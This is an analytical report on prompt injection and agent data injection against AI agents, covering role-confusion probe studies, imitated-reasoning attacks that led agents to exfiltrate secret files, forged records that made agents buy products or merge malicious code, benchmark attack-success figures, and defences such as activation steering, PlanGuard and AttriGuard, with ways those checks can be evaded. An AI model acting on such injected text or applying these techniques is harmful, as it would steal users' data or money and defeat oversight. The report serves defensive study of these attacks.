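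| Model | Userness of user text in user tags | Userness of the same text in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The probes were trained on tags alone, yet responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents text that sounds like a user's in much the same way as text tagged as a user's. They found the same pattern for reasoning. In a sample conversation with gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags.

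A probe shows that a simple classifier can extract some information from the activations, but not that this information affects what the model does. The four models were also fairly small, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### The agent experiments

Ye and colleagues also tested whether such text could hijack a working agent. The agent could run commands on a computer, and its workspace contained a file of secrets. Its task was to summarise a Wikipedia page, and they tested 100 pages, each in two versions. One contained a hidden command, written as if by the user, to send the file to an outside server. The other added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that sending the file was permitted. In the transcript they published, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

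The ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With the imitated reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%. A language model judged the transcripts and counted any attempt to send the file as a success, whether or not the upload worked.

The study's main models all came from OpenAI: o4-mini, released in April 2025, and gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and three sizes of GPT-5, all released in August 2025. They were more than a year old by October 2026, so these rates do not describe current models. Ye and colleagues expected further training to teach models to recognise this attack, but doubted that it would fix the underlying confusion, since an attacker could try a pattern that the training had not covered.

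A separate test examined whether role confusion also explains ordinary injections, which don't imitate the model's reasoning. It used 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, all with the same command but with 212 different framings around it. The framings labeled the command as coming from the user, from another source, or from no stated source. Userness was measured for the command alone, not the framing. The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

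Framings that claim to come from the user might simply be better attacks for some unrelated reason. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84u − 0.64t

U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, u is 1 if the framing claims the user role, and t is 1 if it claims the tool role. Both u and t are 0 for the baseline, a framing that claims the assistant role. Raising Userness by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Claiming the user role instead of the assistant role multiplies them by about 2.3, as much as a 14-point rise in Userness.

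Measured confusion thus predicts success even among framings that claim the same role. This is still only an association, because the framings also differed in layout and wording, and any feature that raised both Userness and compliance would produce the same pattern.

### Does role confusion cause the hijack?

The best experimental evidence from Ye and colleagues is a style ablation, in which another language model rewrote the imitated reasoning to make the same argument without sounding like the target model. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average probability that the probes assigned to the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

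This is good evidence that style affects whether an attack succeeds. However, the experiment used harmful requests typed into a chat, with no agent and no tool output. Rewriting a paragraph also changes many things at once, so the result can't establish that the attack failed because the model's role representation changed.

A more direct method is to alter the activations and leave the text alone, as Russinovich did with CounterSteer. He collected pairs of runs that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, averaged the activations on each side and took the difference. This gives a direction, d, in the space of activations. While the model reads a tool result, the serving software changes the activation h of every token in it at a few chosen layers:

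h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the typical spread of activations along d, α sets the strength of the change, and the rescaling keeps h at its original length. The software applies the same change to all tool output, so it doesn't need a detector to identify malicious text.

Russinovich accepted a direction as causal only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injections and adding it made the model follow more, with the model still able to do its work in both cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. Four of the five models passed both the subtraction and addition tests. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, where attacks already succeeded every time, so adding the direction could not raise the rate.

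This is stronger causal evidence, but for a slightly different cause, because the direction d separates runs in which the model complied from runs in which it resisted, whatever the reason. Russinovich separately tested a direction that captures the difference between the user and tool roles. Steering along this role direction alone changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B it had no effect at a matched strength, although steering along d did.

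Ye and colleagues found high Userness under tool tags on a Qwen3-30B model too. A model can evidently represent a command as user-like without that representation causing it to comply. Ye and colleagues ran their 1,000-attempt test only on gpt-oss-20b, which is also the only model on which Russinovich found that the role direction had a causal effect. He did not settle whether it has one in the other three models.

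Even on gpt-oss-20b, present evidence supports role confusion only as a partial cause of intent hijack. In 96% of Russinovich's samples, the injected text scored as more tool-like on the probe than the legitimate record beside it. But successful attacks had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers he examined. An injection may therefore only need to look more user-like than other injections, not fully like a user's message. For other models, role confusion is so far a plausible hypothesis.

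Russinovich also found a direction that separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it had no effect, with success rates of 29.9% and 30.3%. A defender may be able to use a signal to detect attacks but not to stop them.

### CounterSteer as a defence

On his AgentDojo cases, CounterSteer reduced the share of attacks that achieved their aim, mostly at a modest cost in ordinary work.

| Model | Attack success without CounterSteer | With CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
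|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded against the defended agent only when the user had given authority to the retrieved content. The other 141 attacks all failed. An automated attacker that rewrote its text in up to six rounds against the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence.

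Part of the defence's effect may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. In one test, attack success was 2.6% with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random direction of the same size. With only six random directions to compare, that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The defence also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. The score of gpt-oss-20b fell by 15.2 percentage points when it had to follow formatting instructions in steered text.

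CounterSteer is weakest against what Russinovich calls parameter manipulation, where the agent makes the call the user wanted but puts the attacker's value in one argument. For example, an email could tell the invoice assistant to use a new account for Harlow Paper. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 test samples. At least one wording worked on 13 samples, compared with 3 of 18 when the attack needed a different tool. A version of the model retrained to resist injections failed on only one sample, though its training had included similar wordings.

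He then looked for the point at which the model commits to the attacker's value. Simple probes could not predict the outcome from the activations on the prompt, scoring about 0.5 (chance), where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.82 to 0.90 when the model was writing the argument. By then, the model had typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. Steering at this later point didn't help, with 4 successes in 65 attempts compared with 5 in 65 without it.

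More sophisticated probes might find an earlier trace. Still, if the harness saves the model's reasoning, an investigator may find the injected sentence there, after the email and before the altered payment.

### Agent data injection

An attacker can also cause harm without giving the agent any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) divides the data an agent reads into two parts. Trusted data (D_T), such as the sender of an email, the identifier of a button or the record of earlier tool calls, comes from the tool or the agent itself. Untrusted data (D_U) is anything an outsider could have written, such as the body of an email.

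With I for the instructions, D_A for the attacker's text and ‖ for adding one text to another, they describe the familiar attack and the new one as follows:

Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I‖D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T‖D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because in both attacks the text sits in untrusted data. The model responds to an instruction injection roughly as if the text had been among its instructions, and to agent data injection roughly as if the text had been part of the trusted record. Agent data injection can work because an email tool marks where each field begins and ends, but a language model parses those marks less strictly than an ordinary program does. Text in the body of an email that resembles a separate record may therefore pass for one.

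Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on released products. They asked three web agents, Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. A planted review described a "Read More" button but gave it the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to read more reviews, it bought the product. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

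In one attack on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the user asked for a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command. In another attack on the same agents, a forged record made it look as if a harmless code change had already been fetched, so the agent approved and merged a malicious change it had never read.

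These products generally asked the user for approval, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome did not specify which element it would click. The coding agents based their explanations on the forged facts, so a dangerous step looked routine.

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 data injections against an agent using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with no defence beyond the model's own training. Of these, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. The data injections may have succeeded more often partly because they were new. The researchers wrote them themselves, while the instruction injections came from AgentDojo, which had been public since 2024. They also counted false answers, such as naming the wrong sender, as successes, so 49.1% is not the rate of harmful actions. Only nine of the 108 attacks involved banking.

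One existing defence, a filter that looks for injected instructions, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the data injections. Another, a model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections. It referred the other 14 to a human, but identified the forged data as the reason in only one of those cases. This is what one would expect if the agent's aim had not changed. A strict system that tracked where data came from stopped all 108, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

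Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that he had not heard of a fix. The site knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

### A forged fact in the invoice run

Suppose the attacker's email to the accounts mailbox contains text that looks to the model like a search of the supplier register, with the attacker's bank account next to Harlow Paper's name. The email contains no instruction. The assistant normally reads the emails at its second call and searches the register at its third. With a forged search already in the prompt, it may skip the real one, much as the coding agents skipped reading the code, and pay £1,240 for invoice HP-2107 into the attacker's account.

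Without the forged text, the assistant would still have tried to pay Harlow Paper £1,240, because the bookkeeper had asked it to. Rewording the same false information neutrally would not stop the payment from going to the attacker if the model still took that information for the firm's own record. The email changed what the assistant took to be true but not its goal, so this is not an intent hijack.

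An email that told the assistant to change Harlow Paper's account could produce the same pay_invoice call. That would be an intent hijack, because the email altered the task. Someone looking only at the payment can't tell which happened. The harness's log may help, because it lists the calls the harness actually carried out. If the log contains no search of the register, the account number must have come from somewhere else.

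The role-confusion account weakens this distinction. A model that treats a command in an email as the bookkeeper's is also acting on a false belief about who gave the command. One could then argue that the assistant is still trying to do what the bookkeeper wants, and that no injection changes its aim. The term "intent hijack" is useful only if "aim" means the task the user actually set. Here that task was to pay this week's approved invoices, so sending out the supplier register is a new aim, while paying an approved invoice into the wrong account is a failed attempt at the original one.

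The forged-maintainer case is harder to classify. The user asked for the maintainer's fix without knowing what it was, so the attacker could choose the entire command. Choi and colleagues say the agent was still performing the user's task, which is correct if the task was to apply whatever the maintainer recommended. Someone who described the agent's aim as running that particular command would call it a hijack.

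Choi and colleagues count data injection as a form of indirect prompt injection, although it needs no instruction. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition that refers to instructions embedded in outside content, so it would exclude a forged record that contains none. OWASP's category of agent goal hijack arguably covers the forged record, since the category includes changes to an agent's decisions as well as its objectives.

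The payment based on a forged fact is still a tool-call anomaly and identity misuse, just as a payment redirected by an instruction would be. If the firm checked only that the assistant had kept to its task, the payment would go through. Payment software that looked up the account in the real register would stop it, whether the email had contained an instruction or a forged fact.

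## How often agents are attacked and how often attacks succeed

To estimate its risk, a firm that runs the invoice assistant needs to know how many injected texts the assistant reads and how often an injection works. The first number is harder to find. If outsiders send the assistant 1,000 injected emails a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the firm should expect about one successful attack a year, compared with about one a century if they send only ten emails a year.

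### Injections on public web pages

In 2026, Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text that tries to instruct AI systems. It found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and they did not use the advanced techniques that researchers had recently published. Some pages told an AI system to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought this was unlikely to work.

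A 32% rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. The selection of pages also varies between versions of the archive, so part of the change may come from which sites were included.

Google notes that the archive leaves out the major social media sites. It also can't contain the accounts mailbox, calendar invitations or private documents, so the invoice firm learns little about its own exposure from the scan.

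The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers expect attacks to grow in scale and complexity.

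These are counts of attempts. A scan can find planted text, but it can't show whether an agent read or obeyed it. Confirming harm requires tracing a loss through an agent's log to the text that caused it. The theft in the Freysa contest can be traced this way.

### How benchmarks count a success

Most published success rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases. In AgentDojo, which Russinovich and Choi and colleagues used, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. It checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are necessary because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack but finish none of the user's tasks.

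AgentDojo's attacks rarely succeed against newer models. In Choi's tests, for example, only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 5, notes that Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks, meaning that they score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's own older injection tests for the same reason.

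Both companies now report results on a harder benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write injections against leading models, and the benchmark reuses the attacks that transferred best from one model to another. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data, destroying files, compromising a system or making a payment the user did not intend.

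The edition Anthropic used in July 2026 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use, and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. The headline figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios. People wrote the attacks beforehand, so the attempts do not represent an attacker who learns from each failure.

### The Gray Swan results

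Gray Swan has since added attacks from later competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Two days later, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the same competitions. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | July 2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
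| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

OpenAI supplied the September figures for its two models, and Anthropic supplied the rest. Newer models from both companies do better than their predecessors on the same edition. But Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September, and GPT-5.6 Sol's also rose, most likely because the attacks were newer. A rate of 2.0% therefore applies to one collection of attacks and may be different for the next.

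OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's protections specifically against injection. This should have favoured Astra, so it doesn't explain Astra's higher rate. The choice of attacks might explain it, because people wrote the attacks against particular models. Anthropic acknowledges that models used in the competitions usually score worse, and leaves them out of its comparison.

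Fable 5.1's low rate is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate per attempt could plausibly be between about 0.02% and 0.16%. Most of the successes were in computer use, where the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

### Browser agents with and without safeguards

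Anthropic tests browser agents separately, in Claude Cowork, a product in which Claude works through a user's browser. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, supplied the attacks, and each scenario allows ten attempts. Anthropic ran every model twice, once with safeguards off and once in auto mode, which combines detectors that inspect incoming text with a classifier that can block outgoing tool calls. The rates below are shares of all attempts.

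| Model | July, safeguards off | July, auto mode | September, safeguards off | September, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 2.64% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the July result a big deal. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards on, but at least one worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios when they were off.

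Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a small real failure rate. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of independent trials, or about 2.3% of scenarios. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. In September, the red-teamers had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, before Anthropic applied them to the newer ones, so nobody had designed them to get past auto mode.

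Neither column describes every user. Anthropic points out that Cowork always runs its incoming-text detectors, so nobody uses it with all the safeguards off. Users who haven't turned on auto mode get the detectors but not the outgoing classifier, and the browser results don't include a figure for that combination.

In Anthropic's older browser test of Opus 4.5, an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 used different attackers and environments, so the higher rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that the later model was easier to attack. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same 129 scenarios in July, so the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% is good evidence of improvement.

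### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Published results let a reader check how well the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, describes real tests.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
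| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The reported rate is lower than the formula predicts in every row, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is much wider at a hundred attempts than at ten.

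The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, so further attempts add nothing to the count, while attacks on the hard ones may never succeed. Averaging over unequal scenarios always gives a lower figure than putting the average probability into the formula.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.46% chance of success at each attempt, and that the other 37% are immune. The average for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.46%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts the model predicts

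0.63 × (1 − 0.9254^10) ≈ 34%

and after a hundred it predicts 63%. The reported figures were 33.6% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, and a hundred attempts can't distinguish an immune scenario from one that would fall at the thousandth. But the data do not require any attacker to have given up or any model to have learned.

The gap is therefore only partly good news for a defender. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed if the invoice assistant resembled one of the vulnerable scenarios in this model, but would fail every time if it resembled one of the immune ones. The firm can't tell from the 63% average which kind of assistant it has, and could only find out by testing its own set-up.

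An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the success rate is 0.1% per reading, the attack will succeed once on average, whether or not the agents' responses are independent. Each recipient gets only one email, so a limit on repeated attempts against one account would not catch this.

### Attackers who adapt

*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. A near-zero rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can change the text. The study predates the models discussed here and does not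 show that they would fail in the same way.

Anthropic cites the study as a reason to supplement fixed benchmarks, which it does with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against new models, with 200 attempts at each. In September the company reported two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The rates below are for models with extended reasoning on.

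| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, detectors on | Scenarios with at least one success, detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but did worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one, so testing with a weak attacker may rank models incorrectly. The detectors cut the success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth, but the attacker still got through at least once in every scenario. Detectors would help most where a failed attempt raises an alarm and somebody acts on it before the next attempt.

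Fable 5.1's results include requests answered by an older model, Opus 4.8. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's software sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which must have failed on roughly nine in ten of the requests it received. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

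The comparison does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the two models did not face the same attacks. The classifier decides which requests Fable 5.1 receives, and the attacks that most resemble hacking probably go to the older model. This difference hardly matters to users, since the product includes both models. A safeguard against people who misuse the model for hacking has made innocent users more exposed to injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

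Anthropic regards Shade as a stress test. Its attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets hundreds of attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every failure. This is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast, but it is weaker for products that anyone can buy, because a criminal could practise on their own accounts, as Nassi and colleagues did with the calendar attacks, without alerting the victim. Gray Swan also did not train Shade against the new models themselves, which puts it at a disadvantage.

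### Self-reported results and missing surfaces

Developers choose which test results to publish, and they run many of the tests themselves. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection on its internal test rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may have learned to resist this attacker in particular. On the Gray Swan attacks, the improvement over Sol was about threefold. Outside tests can contain errors too. Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some runs in Anthropic's earlier cards, where models marked as working without extended reasoning had used it.

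Results for one kind of attack or one setting (coding, a browser, a mailbox) do not apply to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against injections typed directly into a chat and a higher one against attacks arriving through tools and outside content. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples but never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

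VentureBeat credited Anthropic with reporting results separately for each surface in its Opus 4.8 card, which it said other developers did not do. The separation matters because attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 31.5% in the browser. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra combines coding, tool use and computer use, so a company that wants only a coding agent can't tell whether its own risk is higher or lower. Anthropic's earlier cards included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but in July the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up.

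Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Anthropic says the attacks that still worked in its September browser test were all in low-severity scenarios. Its own staff judged the severity by hand.

The published figure closest to the invoice firm's situation is probably Fable 5.1's 0.0% attack success rate in tool use. But Anthropic defines robustness by how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction. An email that forges an entry in the supplier register contains no instruction, so a model could score perfectly on that measure and still send Harlow Paper's £1,240 to the wrong account.

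## Tool-call anomalies and how they are detected

A payment to the wrong account does the same harm whether the model followed an injected instruction or relied on forged data, so defenders can check what an agent is about to do without first working out why. The harness has every tool call in structured form before running it, so it can compare the call with a record of what the agent should be doing. The result depends heavily on which record it uses.

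### Three reference points

A tool-call anomaly is a tool call that departs from the user's task, the agent's past behaviour or a written policy. These standards can conflict. Suppose the invoice firm's policy lets the assistant email only staff and pay only accounts in the supplier register, and that last month the firm added a limit of £5,000 per payment.

| Proposed call | User's task | Past behaviour | Written policy |
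|---|---|---|---|
| Email the list of payments to the bookkeeper | Departs, because the bookkeeper asked only for payments | Fits, because the assistant does this every week | Fits |
| Pay the first invoice from a newly approved supplier | Fits | Departs, because the account is new | Fits |
| Pay an approved invoice for £6,000 | Fits | Fits, because the assistant paid similar sums before the limit | Departs |
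| Email the supplier register to an outside address | Departs | Departs | Departs |

Only the last call is an attack. The others are ordinary office work, but each would set off an alarm at a firm that relied only on the wrong reference point. Where attacks are rare, most anomalies will be harmless.

A hijacked call can also look normal. The bookkeeper's sentence names no bank accounts, so a payment to the attacker's account doesn't contradict anything in it, even though the bookkeeper never intended that payment. A baseline doesn't help if the attacker was already receiving payments during the weeks the firm used to build it, and a policy covers only the cases its writers anticipated.

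### Grades of hijacked call

Russinovich grades hijacked calls by how much of the call the attacker controls. The examples apply his three grades to the invoice run.

| Grade | What the attacker achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | A call to a tool the attacker chose, with content the attacker chose | send_mail; to: an address outside the firm; attachment: the supplier register |
| Parameter manipulation | A chosen value in one argument of a legitimate call | pay_invoice; invoice: HP-2107; amount: 1240.00; account: the attacker's |
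| Contamination | Stray text in a legitimate call that the attacker did not target | send_mail; to: the bookkeeper; body: the three payments and a sentence from the attacker's email |

In the payment example, the tool, invoice number and amount are correct. Only the account differs from the ordinary run, and someone reading the log would have to look up Harlow Paper in the register to notice the difference.

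Russinovich counts tool hijack and parameter manipulation as compromises. He reports contamination separately and doesn't count it as a compromise, because the attacker has not achieved the intended aim. The classification therefore depends on what the attacker wanted, which a log does not record. For example, a sentence copied into an outgoing email would be contamination in the invoice run but parameter manipulation in the Morris II worm, which relied on such copying to spread.

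The boundary between the top two grades can also move. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that need extra tools from those that misuse the tools the user's task requires. Emailing the supplier register takes only search_files and send_mail, both of which the assistant uses in an ordinary week. If the confirmation email counts as part of the task, the theft needs no extra tool, even though the attacker chose the entire call. He and colleagues consider this kind of attack harder to stop because a defender can't take away tools the task needs.

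### PlanGuard compares calls with a plan

An indirect attacker can't change the user's request. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use that request to produce a list of acceptable calls before the agent reads anything from outside. Their method has four steps:

1. A separate model, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool definitions. It lists the calls that the request requires, including their arguments.
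2. When the agent proposes a call, PlanGuard holds it and searches the list. If the list contains exactly the same call, the call goes ahead.
3. If the tool does not appear on the list at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
4. If the tool appears with different arguments, another model, the verifier, decides whether the difference is harmless. It receives the request, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning.

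The fourth step exists because two models rarely write the same argument identically. For example, one may write a date as "last_week" and the other as "lastweek".

Gong and Deng say it is "mathematically impossible" for the attacker to influence the plan, because the planner never receives retrieved content. But the planner also reads tool definitions, so this holds only if none of them came from a malicious tool server.

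Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the agent, the planner and the verifier. Because the model might have refused many attacks on its own, they instructed the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. Attacks then succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. Because of that instruction, the 72.8% doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against an agent that a company would deploy.

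The zero is also less informative than it looks. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' aims, so comparing tool names probably caught most of the attacks. The benchmark provides little evidence about detecting a legitimate payment call with an altered account.

The verifier mattered much more for false alarms. Without it, PlanGuard blocked every call that differed from the plan, which stopped 27.0% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38.0% in the other. With the verifier, those figures fell to 0.97% and 3.28%. Gong and Deng report an overall rate of 1.49%, below the simple average of the two, so the half with fewer false alarms must be weighted more heavily.

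They did not measure the added time or expense, but describe the overhead as two extra model runs, one each for the planner and verifier. In their algorithm, however, the verifier runs again for every call whose arguments differ from the plan. The invoice assistant would have to run it at least three times, because the planner can't know the suppliers' account numbers in advance.

Those three payments show the main weakness. Gong and Deng acknowledge that when a user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but has nothing to check its details against. The bookkeeper's request has the same problem. The verifier would receive the attacker's account number, a plan that doesn't include the correct number, and the agent's explanation of its choice.

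That explanation may contain the injected text, since the models Russinovich tested typically quoted the injected sentence in their reasoning. PlanGuard passes this reasoning to the verifier, so the attacker's words could reach the model that judges the call. Gong and Deng discuss attacks on the verifier through the call's arguments and consider them difficult, but did not run any.

The weekly confirmation email causes the opposite problem. The planner doesn't receive the firm's standing instructions, so it may leave send_mail off the list. PlanGuard would then block both the email that leaks the supplier register and the harmless one to the bookkeeper. If the planner includes send_mail, both emails are sent or reach the verifier.

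### AttriGuard reruns the agent on weakened text

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, compares each tool call with what the agent would have done if the outside text had kept its facts but lost most of its power to direct the agent. This is similar to the comparison with neutral text that can identify an intent hijack, but AttriGuard does it automatically before every call.

They define the influence of outside text on a call c as

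CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and p₀ is the probability when the text supplies only information. If the assistant would email the supplier register 60% of the time after reading the attacker's email, but 1% of the time after a neutral version, CE is log 60, or about 4.1. For a payment with probabilities of 95% and 90%, CE is about 0.05. A high value suggests that the outside text is driving the call.

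Providers of closed models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on one rerun. After the agent proposes a call, a second model rewrites the newest tool results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, so text resembling a tool call no longer looks like one. It also turns anything addressed to the reader into a report of what the text contains. For example, an order to email the supplier register becomes a statement that the text mentions emailing it. A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons, such as a claim that the user's task can't finish without a certain payment.

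The agent then chooses again, with the same request and record of its earlier calls but with the rewritten results. Keeping the earlier calls fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for harmless reasons. If the rerun produces the same call, AttriGuard allows the original. If the rerun doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning, and the agent continues with the task. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still serves the user's request.

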